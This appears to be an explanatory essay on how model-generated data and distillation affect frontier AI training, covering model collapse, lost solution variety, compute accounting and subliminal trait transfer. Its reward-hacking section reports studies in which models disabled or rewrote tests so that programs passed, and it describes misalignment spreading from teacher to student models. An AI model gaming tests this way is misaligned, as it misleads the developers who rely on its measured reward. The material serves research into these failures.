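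Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, then had it continue passages from those articles to produce a dataset of the same size. They trained the next generation on that dataset and repeated the process. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better), was 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after training on the real articles. Models trained on generated text lost part of this improvement, a loss the paper describes as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". The loss was minor when each generation also saw a random 10% of the original data, although these models also trained for ten passes instead of five. The models generated text by beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations, so the experiment probably removed unusual wording faster than random sampling would have.

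Developers normally keep their old data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared the effects of replacing old data and adding to it. The researchers trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on simple children's stories, and had each generation write a new collection of the same size. Prediction error rose over the generations when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the researchers added them to everything collected so far.

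The second approach also gave the models more data, so the researchers tried wholly synthetic datasets that grew just as fast but left out the original stories. The models still got worse, though more slowly, which evidently means that keeping the original stories mattered. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written those stories, so the protection came from keeping a fixed set of data, whether or not a human wrote it.

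The researchers also worked out a simple case exactly, in which each generation fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Let $C$ be the first generation's error. After $n$ generations, the expected errors are

$$E_{\text{replace}}=Cn,\qquad E_{\text{add}}=C\left(1+\frac14+\frac19+\cdots+\frac1{n^2}\right)\le\frac{\pi^2}{6}C$$

After ten generations, the squared error is ten times the original if new data replace old. If the data accumulate instead, it is only 1.55 times the original, and it never exceeds 1.65 times however many generations follow. The $i$-th generation's data make up a fraction $1/i$ of the total when they arrive, so their noise adds only $1/i^2$ of the original squared error. Accumulation worked less well in a test with image models, where it slowed the rise in error but did not stop it.

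Recent theory keeps the same distinction. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable under full replacement, and cites an argument that languages with little text may suffer earlier and more severely. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives a minimum for the damage in that setting, on a scale from 0 to 1. With $n$ generations, $m$ samples per generation and data of effective dimension $d$, it is

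$$1-\exp\left(-\frac{n^2d}{128\pi m}\right)$$

For a million samples and $d=100$, this comes to 0.0025% after ten generations and 22% after a thousand. The true damage could be larger, but based on the formula, a developer training only a handful of generations has little reason to expect severe damage. The same work concludes that keeping even 1% real data changes the result.

Replacing all the earlier data with new model outputs can also work if a filter adds information. *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025) reports that models improved even when each round of self-training used only newly generated, filtered solutions, with one per question so that the dataset never grew.

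A frontier pipeline is much closer to accumulation with a filter than to Shumailov and colleagues' experiment, because human-written text, verifiers and recorded agent sessions all add information from outside the models. A single stage can come closer to replacement, as in Solar Open's mostly synthetic mid-training. Collapse could stop progress for a developer that trained only on raw model output, but in a pipeline with human text and filters it would more likely slow progress on rare material, such as small languages. OpenAI and Google do not publish their proportions of synthetic data, so outsiders cannot check how far they are from collapse.

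### Loss of variety

Selection can narrow a model's range even when the verifier is perfect and samples are unlimited. Suppose a model tries algebra on 80% of its attempts and a diagram on 20%, and algebra works half the time and a diagram a quarter of the time. Algebra outnumbers diagrams by 4 to 1 among all attempts and by 8 to 1 among accepted ones. If the student copies the accepted mix and success rates stay the same, that ratio doubles every round. After five rounds, the model draws a diagram in less than 1% of attempts, even on problems that only a diagram would solve.

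Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, measured how varied Qwen3-4B-Thinking's solutions were over five rounds of self-training on grade-school maths. The measure was similarity, which is how much the wording of different solutions to the same problem overlaps. The model began at 80.5% accuracy.

| Solutions kept for training | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 3 | Accuracy, round 5 | Similarity, round 1 | Similarity, round 5 |
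|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at random | 82.1% | 78.1% | 73.2% | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Right answer | 84.8% | 86.6% | 85.8% | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Most common answer | 84.0% | 86.1% | 85.1% | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Right answer, reasoning passes checks | 84.2% | 88.2% | 91.0% | 0.30 | 0.35 |

Variety fell under every filtering rule, but it fell most without a filter, so filtering is not always the main cause. Training a model repeatedly on its own writing can make it repetitive even without a filter.

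Results from other studies differ on when variety begins to decline. *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that expert iteration made solutions more varied for two rounds, but variety then mostly levelled off or slipped. In *Progress or Regress?* (2024), accuracy rose over repeated rounds while solutions became more alike in wording, meaning and logic.

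Reinforcement learning (RL) can reduce variety more sharply. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) counts how many different correct solutions, beyond the first, a model finds in eight attempts. After RL, this number fell by 98% to 99% in a 500-million-parameter model and by 42% to 72% in larger ones. The share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts did not consistently fall, so an ordinary benchmark could miss the change.

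Losing variety mostly slows progress, because the next round has fewer approaches to choose from, and it may explain some of the losses in pass@k at large k. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes the collapse to continued training on problems the model can already solve. The model learned early in training to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. Accuracy on new problems mostly levelled off after the first few training passes, so stopping earlier or removing solved problems might preserve variety with little loss of accuracy.

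### Right answers from bad reasoning

In Zhang's experiment, the strictest filter recalculated each solution's arithmetic, checked for contradictory intermediate values, and enforced simple rules, such as no negative numbers of people. It rejected about 34% of the solutions with right answers. The model trained on the rest kept improving for all five rounds, while the model trained on every right answer peaked in round 3. Bad reasoning seems to have slowed progress but not stopped it.

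The 34% is a rough estimate of how much reasoning was bad, because the filter found contradictions by simple text matching and accepted a solution even if a fifth of its arithmetic was wrong. Some of the improvement under every rule may come from the model learning to finish within the test's limit of 2,048 tokens.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) gives a much lower estimate for a different set of problems. Of 237 reasoning traces, 24 contained an error but reached the right answer, and only two of those lacked a valid argument for it. In many of the others, the model corrected itself or the error did not matter. Filtering out every trace with an error would discard useful examples of recovering from a mistake, but checking only the final answers would let through the two traces without a valid argument.

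### Reward hacking that survives the filter

Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the task, for example by rewriting a test so that any program passes. A verifier with systematic blind spots encourages it. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compares RL runs with different kinds of verifier error. When the verifier was systematically too generous, the measured reward diverged from the true reward within the first few steps. Random errors only held back the true reward.

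*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measured how hacking passes from teacher to student. The task gives a model a solution file and a test file, and asks it to combine several numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both files, so it can either solve the puzzle or tamper with the test. A separate check, which the model never sees, determines whether the answer is correct.

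OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 solutions, and the 15,599 that passed the test were kept. Fewer than 200 of these, about 1.2%, were hacks, which o4-mini sometimes wrote when it couldn't find a solution. By the usual measure, the test was an excellent filter, since nearly 99% of the solutions it accepted were right.

Without this data, only two of eight models learned to hack during RL. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the filtered solutions, several more did. They rarely hacked at first, but RL rewarded the few hacks they tried, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct eventually hacked in 96.3% of its answers. Its hacks almost always disabled the test. A smaller model that learned to hack through RL alone changed the puzzle's target instead, so the data may have taught a particular trick as well as a tendency to cheat. Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

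As hacking took over, true performance often fell while the measured reward rose, so a developer looking only at the reward would have thought training was working. The hacking also carried over to other programming tests. The inherited error both stopped real progress and harmed safety. In a real pipeline, the hacked solutions could then become training data for the next model.

Removing every hack from the training data may not stop a model from learning to hack. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, researchers told GPT-4o-mini to pass programming tests even if that meant writing special code for incorrect tests, and it wrote such code 28% of the time. They kept only the honest solutions, removed the instruction, and trained the model on them. It then hacked far more on new problems, nearly as much as a model trained in the normal way on hacks alone. Half of the honest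 solutions mentioned the test cases in their reasoning, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. The researchers think this is almost certainly not why today's frontier models hack. But Cursor's hint-based training of Composer 2.5 is similar, so developers using such methods have reason to check how the hint affects the trained model.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless version of the same problem in frontier models. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward used to train an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. But during training, the habit grew by almost the same proportion in answers without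 that personality.

OpenAI later found many such words in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. It removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI does not separate the effect of the copied examples from that of RL. A habit of flattering users or hiding mistakes would be much harder to filter out than the word "goblin", which is easy to search for.

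### Subliminal learning

A student can even acquire a trait that its training data never mention. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment in these steps:

1. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
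3. Researchers discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A copy of the original model, without the prompt, trains on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
5. Researchers ask this student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

The student often names cats much more than before. Harmful traits can spread the same way. Cloud and colleagues found that students inherited misalignment, meaning harmful or deceptive tendencies, from numbers, code and reasoning traces.

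Cloud and colleagues mostly failed to pass traits between models that had started from different random weights. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were an exception, and according to an OpenAI developer they shared an initialisation. A simplified version of the theory explains why this might matter. Let $\Delta$ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let $J$ describe how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move in the direction $J^\top J\Delta$. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

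$$\Delta^\top J^\top J\Delta=\|J\Delta\|^2\ge0$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, even if the outputs are only numbers. If the two models start with different weights, they have different versions of $J$, and the guarantee fails. The argument covers only one small step, although *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) reports evidence from handwritten digits that the alignment can last for many steps.

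The effect can be fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. Transfer was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, challenge the idea that the effect depends on LoRA or a shared initialisation. They did get transfer when training all the weights of Pythia-160M, a small base model. They also trained students on numbers from many combinations of models, and compared them with control students whose teachers had no special preference:

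| Pythia teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initialisation, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initialisation, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Traits can pass between models that don't share an initialisation, but they passed through numbers much more strongly between copies of the same model. With on-policy distillation, same-model pairs had no consistent advantage. The students acquired animal preferences even when the researchers removed animal words from the text, partly because the teacher's probabilities still favoured those words.

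### The risk for specialists, and what developers can check

Traits transfer most easily under the conditions used to train DeepSeek-V4 and similar models, where the student learns from the token probabilities of specialist models that usually share its base model. If a coding specialist learns to cheat during RL, the student might inherit that tendency even by learning from the specialist's token probabilities on honest code.

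Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested something close to this in models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They misaligned one copy of a model, then had it teach another copy on harmless prompts. On-policy distillation passed on more misalignment than SFT on the teacher's answers. However, the teachers were deliberately misaligned, and the experiment did not merge several specialists, in which case the others might dilute or counteract a bad one.

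*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) reports that a judge model's hidden trait can also reach a student through the judge's scores alone, which would make the choice of grader matter as well. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) found that when a trait reached the first student in a chain of models, it faded slowly over later generations but did not disappear.

Subliminal learning does not necessarily lower a model's scores, so it is mainly a safety problem rather than an obstacle to progress. Filtering text for bad content is not enough to prevent it. Askin and colleagues conclude that safe distillation depends on the teacher's alignment, so the most direct precaution is to test each specialist before the merge. Tang and colleagues found that teachers with similar visible preferences could pass them on to very different degrees, so a developer should also examine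 what the specialist trained on.

A developer can then train a control student with a teacher that lacks the suspect training, and compare the two students. The tests should cover several system prompts, since a trait may show up under only one. They should also check for traits related to the teacher's own, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students can pick up those instead.

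Using a teacher from a different base model may reduce transfer through text, but Tang and colleagues' results suggest that it offers less protection when the student learns from probabilities. The student could also lose the advantage that Hong and colleagues found in sibling teachers. If a developer finds the problem, retraining may be a better remedy. Askin and colleagues restored the student's alignment in their tests by using either an aligned teacher or aligned examples from almost any one type of task.

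## How much of the frontier's advance is due to distillation?

No public evidence shows what share of the frontier's advance is due to distillation. Base models, spending on reinforcement learning (RL), training algorithms, the supply of checkable problems and the data generated by older models have all improved together, and developers rarely change one while holding the others constant. The most likely explanation is that RL on checkable problems produced most of the recent gain in reasoning, starting from base models good enough to learn from it. Distillation gives that RL a better starting point and passes its results on to the next model. It probably helps substantially, but nobody has published a frontier-scale test of how much progress would remain without it.

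### Why the credit is hard to divide

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as needing less training compute to reach the same capability, through better algorithms or better data. Forecasters commonly call all of this "algorithmic progress", so their estimates already include whatever older models' outputs contribute. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that a large fraction of this progress comes from better data. Even the switch to RL with checkable answers, which that article counts among the few big algorithmic changes, depended on good datasets.

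*Pretraining progress is mostly data* tests this idea in small training runs, using open recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. It attributes most of the gain to data but does not examine whether synthetic data can extend a limited corpus, which is the question most relevant to distillation.

The effects of compute and algorithms are also hard to separate. *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, from MIT FutureTech, reports that most of the innovations tested help about equally at every scale and together improve efficiency by less than a factor of ten. Most of the past decade's efficiency gains came from innovations whose benefit grows with compute, so part of the progress that appears to come from better algorithms is due to using more compute.

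Even a complete set of experiments would not give a single answer, because the effects of distillation and other training methods interact. Suppose a base model solves 20% of a set of problems. RL alone would raise this to 50%, training on an older model's traces alone to 45%, and both together to 60%. The traces add 25 points if the developer counts them first, and 10 if it counts them after RL.

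Developers' accounts don't separate the causes either. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that DeepSeek kept its post-training algorithms standard, and credits "essentially all of the observed gains" to better synthesized data and practice environments. The pipeline produces tasks, reference solutions and reward signals, builds environments for agents, and filters the results. Older models presumably write much of this material, but an environment that runs real software also gives the new model feedback that doesn't come from an older one.

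### A stronger model from less compute

GPT-5 is useful evidence because OpenAI probably trained it with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to post-training. Until late 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. The methods behind reasoning models then let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same result by spending $20 million and $2 million. The tenfold reduction is a rough estimate and varies by benchmark.

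In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the leading models used less than three times its training compute, so larger pretraining runs can't explain most of the progress of that period.

However, the GPT-5 example does not separate the effect of RL from that of distillation. OpenAI's o3 wrote training material for GPT-5, so some of the saving may come from o3's data. Epoch AI asks whether a model's training compute should include the compute spent on a larger model that writes its data. Epoch AI's comparison also covers only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on research compute, including experiments, was about $5 billion in 2024 and was projected to reach $9 billion in 2025.

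### What R1's reasoning data cost

*DeepSeek-R1* contains enough detail to estimate the price of one round of distillation. The fine-tuning set for Dev3 included about 627,000 reasoning traces in mathematics, code, science and logic, with 4.06 billion tokens in total. DeepSeek kept only correct attempts but does not say how many it rejected. If one attempt in four was accepted, and the rejected ones were about as long, the teacher wrote 16.2 billion tokens. With 37 billion active parameters, and two operations per parameter for each token, this took

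$$2\times(37\times10^{9})\times(16.2\times10^{9})\approx1.2\times10^{21}$$

Pretraining V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens, at six operations per parameter, took

$$6\times(37\times10^{9})\times(14.8\times10^{12})\approx3.3\times10^{24}$$

so writing the traces cost about 0.04% as much. If only one attempt in 20 was accepted, the share would still be below 0.2%.

This leaves out the RL that made the teacher. DeepSeek gives the costs in hours on H800 chips, which it prices at $2 each:

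| Item | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

Dev2 wrote the reasoning traces, and making Dev2 required R1-Zero's traces and a further round of RL. Training R1-Zero alone took 20 times as many GPU-hours as creating the data. The 41,000 GPU-hours for R1 include an unspecified amount for Dev2's RL, so producing the teacher took between 20 and 28 times as many GPU-hours as creating the data. This estimate excludes DeepSeek's preparatory experiments on a smaller model, which used older chips.

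According to DeepSeek's report, pretraining V3 took about 2.66 million H800 GPU hours. Creating the data took 0.2% as many GPU hours, and the whole project took 5.5% as many. The data's share is higher in hours than in operations partly because chips perform fewer operations per hour when generating text than when training on it.

Distillation can contribute a lot even when it takes little compute. A developer that already has a good teacher gives up almost nothing by using it, since the same 5,000 hours would have lengthened V3's pretraining by only 0.2% and hardly changed the model. At equal compute, the main question is therefore who pays to develop the teacher.

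### When distillation wins at equal compute

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, worked through this accounting for pretraining, where the student learns to match a teacher's token probabilities. Let $N_S$ and $N_T$ be the student's and teacher's parameters, and $D_S$ and $D_T$ the tokens each trains on. In simplified form, the total compute is

$$C\approx6N_SD_S+a\cdot2N_TD_S+b\cdot6N_TD_T$$

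Here $a$ is 1 if the budget includes running the teacher and 0 if not, and $b$ does the same for training it. The choice makes a large difference. Take a student with 3 billion parameters that trains on 300 billion tokens, and a teacher with 7 billion that trained on 140 billion:

| What the budget includes | Total operations | Tokens the student could train on without a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Student only | $5.4\times10^{21}$ | 300 billion |
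| Student and running the teacher | $9.6\times10^{21}$ | 533 billion |
| Student and training the teacher | $11.3\times10^{21}$ | 627 billion |
| All three | $15.5\times10^{21}$ | 860 billion |

The third row applies when the developer stores the teacher's probabilities and reuses them for many students.

Busbridge and colleagues trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted a formula to the results. If a developer must train a teacher for just one student, ordinary training always gives the better student. If the teacher already exists or serves many students, distillation gives the better student up to some amount of compute, which rises with the student's size. With more compute than that, ordinary training catches up.

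A leading company usually has a teacher already, because it sells last year's model. That favours distillation, but frontier students train on so much text that ordinary training may have caught up with it. The experiments are too small to show whether it has.

The study also leaves out teachers trained by RL with a verifier, which make the loop interesting because they have learned things their pretraining text did not teach them directly. The study's teacher and student both learned from ordinary web text, and the researchers measured how well the student predicted more of it. Such a teacher can't offer anything the text doesn't already contain, so ordinary training should eventually do better than distillation. The study therefore gives strong reason to be careful about accounting, but it is only weak evidence about reasoning traces.

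### What copying between companies shows

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that a company can't overtake a rival by training on that rival's outputs, which suggests that distillation alone isn't enough to advance the frontier. The article considers three ways that developers with about a tenth of the leaders' compute might make up the difference: inventing better methods, reproducing the leaders' methods, and training on the leaders' outputs. Only new methods or better data of their own could put them ahead. Training on the leaders' outputs might cut the compute needed for broadly similar capability several-fold, which would narrow the tenfold gap but not close it.

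The evidence for "several-fold" is thin, as Epoch AI says. Ai2's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe. OpenAI's small models may have several times fewer parameters than the full versions, and people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but the small models do worse on tests of factual recall. When DeepSeek distilled R1's data into Qwen models, the apparent saving in pretraining compute was several-fold on GPQA and more than a hundredfold on MATH. Such a large difference between benchmarks suggests that distillation can raise some scores much more than general ability.

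The supply of text doesn't limit distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting Claude's outputs, and MiniMax allegedly gathered at least 10 million exchanges. If each exchange averaged 10,000 tokens, that would be at least 100 billion tokens, about 25 times as many as R1's reasoning traces contained.

*How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (Lambert, 2026) argues that copied traces mainly give a model an initial way of reasoning, during mid-training or supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They help most when a developer enters a new field. For example, a company whose model is weak at research-level physics could start by collecting a frontier model's answers. It would still need a long period of generating and filtering more data, followed by extensive RL. Lambert argues that as developers spend more on RL, training on copied traces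 accounts for less of the final result.

Some researchers have another reason to think commentators overstate the importance of copying. American companies also train on expert demonstrations, but they buy many of them from human specialists through data vendors. Chinese companies could hire specialists at home, but they use models because models are cheaper. On this view, losing access to Claude would raise a Chinese developer's costs without slowing it much. RL can also start from a model's own occasional successes instead of demonstrations.

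These arguments are persuasive about followers but apply poorly to the leading company. Followers can learn from a model stronger than their own, which the leader can't do, so their gains from distillation may overstate the leader's. But followers also have less information to work with, since companies such as OpenAI show users only a summary of a model's reasoning, so their gains may instead understate the leader's.

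### What a developer's own loop adds

A developer has its older models' full reasoning traces, token probabilities, failed attempts and the reward for each one, as well as the verifiers. RL generates much of this data anyway. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) compares standard distillation with reusing attempts saved from the teacher's RL. For one mathematics teacher, the standard method needed 96,000 new responses, or 58.3 million tokens, while reuse needed none. Simply training on the saved attempts worked less well than standard distillation, but a two-stage recipe closed most of the gap.

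The best large-scale account comes from Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026). Microsoft used no model-written text in 30 trillion tokens of pretraining or 3.55 trillion of mid-training, and tried to remove such text from the pages it collected. Without reasoning traces to copy, its model had to learn to reason through RL. Microsoft later fine-tuned a fresh mid-trained model on about a million traces from the RL-trained model. The new model matched the old one, and RL continued from there. Microsoft did this after training runs crashed and whenever a better base model became available, to avoid repeating the earlier RL.

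Microsoft AI found that traces from several late stages of RL worked better than traces from the final model alone, probably because they were more varied. Using far more than a million traces added little and left the model less room to explore. Removing wrong answers made little difference, perhaps because RL had already shaped the reasoning in all the traces.

A developer can evidently get close to the frontier without older models' text in pretraining. MAI-Thinking-1 scored 97.0% on AIME 2025 and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks, without learning to reason from any other company's model. Its base model also predicted unseen technical text better than the base models of DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2, though not as well as the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But Microsoft presents MAI-Thinking-1 as among the strongest models of its size, not the strongest overall, and relied on distillation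 to carry progress between base models. Microsoft did not train a second version that started RL from scratch on the last base model, so it is unclear how much that transfer improved the final model.

Distillation's effect may be larger because these benefits can build on each other. A stronger model solves harder problems, so it produces traces its predecessor could not have written. It also catches subtler mistakes and builds more practice environments. Gwern's theory that o1 served as a source of training data for o3 is one version of this idea. If each generation improves the next one's data, distillation's share of progress could grow even as RL takes more of the compute.

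### What limits the loop's speed

Usable problems are scarce. To make software tasks for RL, Microsoft AI started with 102 million pull requests (proposed changes to public code). About 4.87 million had a linked problem report and the other features it needed. An automated agent built a working environment for 2.08 million of these, 745,000 had tests that could distinguish a broken program from a fixed one, and 266,000 passed the final checks. Microsoft also trained only on problems that the model solved in 10% to 80% of attempts, so a problem becomes unusable once the model improves enough to solve it more often.

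Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) judged that a shortage of useful environments was holding back RL, but expected companies to expand the supply quickly. The automated pipelines in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash suggest this has been happening. Models now do part of the work of creating environments, so new problems are partly a product of older models.

The need for verifiers is a second limit. Microsoft dropped questions that had no checkable answer, and turned proof problems into questions with a definite answer because judging proofs would have needed a stronger model. Formal proof checkers remove that obstacle for some mathematics, but they can't judge essays or business plans. In R1's second round of RL, DeepSeek used rewards from preference models in only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on them risked reward hacking. The R1 team concluded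 that progress depends on hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough compute for RL.

Compute for generating attempts becomes a serious limit when problems are hard. R1's accepted traces averaged about 6,500 tokens, and the estimate above assumed four attempts for each. If a model with the same 37 billion active parameters instead succeeded once in 1,000 attempts, each 100,000 tokens long, one success would take 100 million tokens and about $7.4\times10^{18}$ operations. A million successes would take $7.4\times10^{24}$, more than twice the compute of V3's pretraining. Extending what a model can do may therefore take as much compute as training a new base model, even though distilling what it already does easily takes very little.

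### What follows for forecasts

Forecasters often project how quickly the compute needed for a given capability will fall. If they count only the student's training, distillation makes the fall look faster than it is. Suppose a new model matches an old one with a third of the compute, but training its teacher took as much compute as training the student. The gain appears to be threefold. Counting the teacher, it is 1.5-fold if the teacher served only this student, or 2.4-fold if the teacher's compute is split evenly among four students.

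Historical trends already include some benefit from model-written data, so a forecaster who adds a separate bonus for distillation would count that benefit twice. The bonus is justified only if the loop in which each model's outputs help train the next is speeding up.

Whether progress speeds up depends on how gains accumulate. Suppose one generation's data cuts the next generation's compute needs by a factor of 1.5. If every generation's data does the same, five generations cut compute needs by a factor of 7.6. If each gain is instead half the previous one on a logarithmic scale, five generations cut them by a factor of 2.2, and the total can never exceed 2.25. Small experiments with a fixed set of problems look like the second case. Those that keep adding new problems or better verifiers look more like the first, but nobody has measured how gains accumulate over five generations of large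 models.

A forecast should therefore model the supply of problems, verifiers and compute for generating attempts, and expect faster progress in mathematics and programming than in fields where checking is slow or subjective. It should also account for the growth of RL. In September 2025, Epoch AI noted that post-training compute was growing too fast to continue at that rate for much more than a year. Once RL uses a large part of the total budget, repeating it from scratch for every new base model takes a lot of compute, so carrying its results forward becomes more valuable.

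### The missing experiment

A direct test would have one developer train two models, with the same fixed amount of compute for each. The first model could use anything that earlier models had produced. The second could use none of their text, traces or token probabilities, and the compute this saved would go to more pretraining and RL. Both would have the same architecture, human-written corpus, problems and verifiers. After RL, the developer would compare the models on new problems, with one attempt and with thousands, to see whether the first model was only more reliable or could also solve more problems. The developer would report the result twice, first counting the compute used to generate the first model's data but not to train its teacher, then also counting a fair share of the teacher's training compute.

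It is hard to define what counts as an earlier model's output. In Microsoft's project, language models chose which passages of some web pages to keep, extracted questions from textbooks, rewrote unclear tasks and judged answers. DeepSeek added no synthetic data to V3's pretraining, but it found many answers written by OpenAI's models in the web pages it had collected. A second run without any output from earlier models might have to exclude most of the recent web text, which would weaken the new model for reasons unrelated to distillation. A more practical design would remove the older models' contributions one at a time, starting with reasoning traces, then rewritten text, then machine-made problems and graders.

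Small versions of the pretraining half exist. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) comes closest, because it compares natural text with model-rewritten text and counts the compute used for rewriting. The best share of rewritten text grew with scale and varied across mathematics, code, question answering and general web text. In a separate test with only 5 billion tokens of natural text, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on rewrites predicted text better than the model that wrote them.

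Other comparisons are less conclusive. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites runs in which NVIDIA trained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each. The model trained on a partly rewritten dataset had an average score of 60.1, compared with 57.0 and 53.2 for models trained on two filtered web datasets, but the datasets were also filtered differently. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) covers about 600 models trained on natural text, synthetic text or a mixture. Its natural text was unfiltered web pages, so any advantage from synthetic text could partly come from cleaning that can be done without rewriting. None of these experiments continues through large-scale RL.

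Small tests can also mislead. Microsoft AI compared a science-heavy mixture of training data with a code-heavy one. Smaller models predicted scientific text better when trained on the science-heavy mixture, but the code-heavy one overtook it midway through a run with 23 billion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens. Microsoft suspects that two repetitive sources in the science-heavy mixture helped small models and held back large ones. Machine-written text, which tends to be repetitive, could have the same effect. A convincing version of the missing experiment would therefore repeat the comparison at several model sizes and track whether the advantage grows or shrinks. This would cost far less than training two frontier models.
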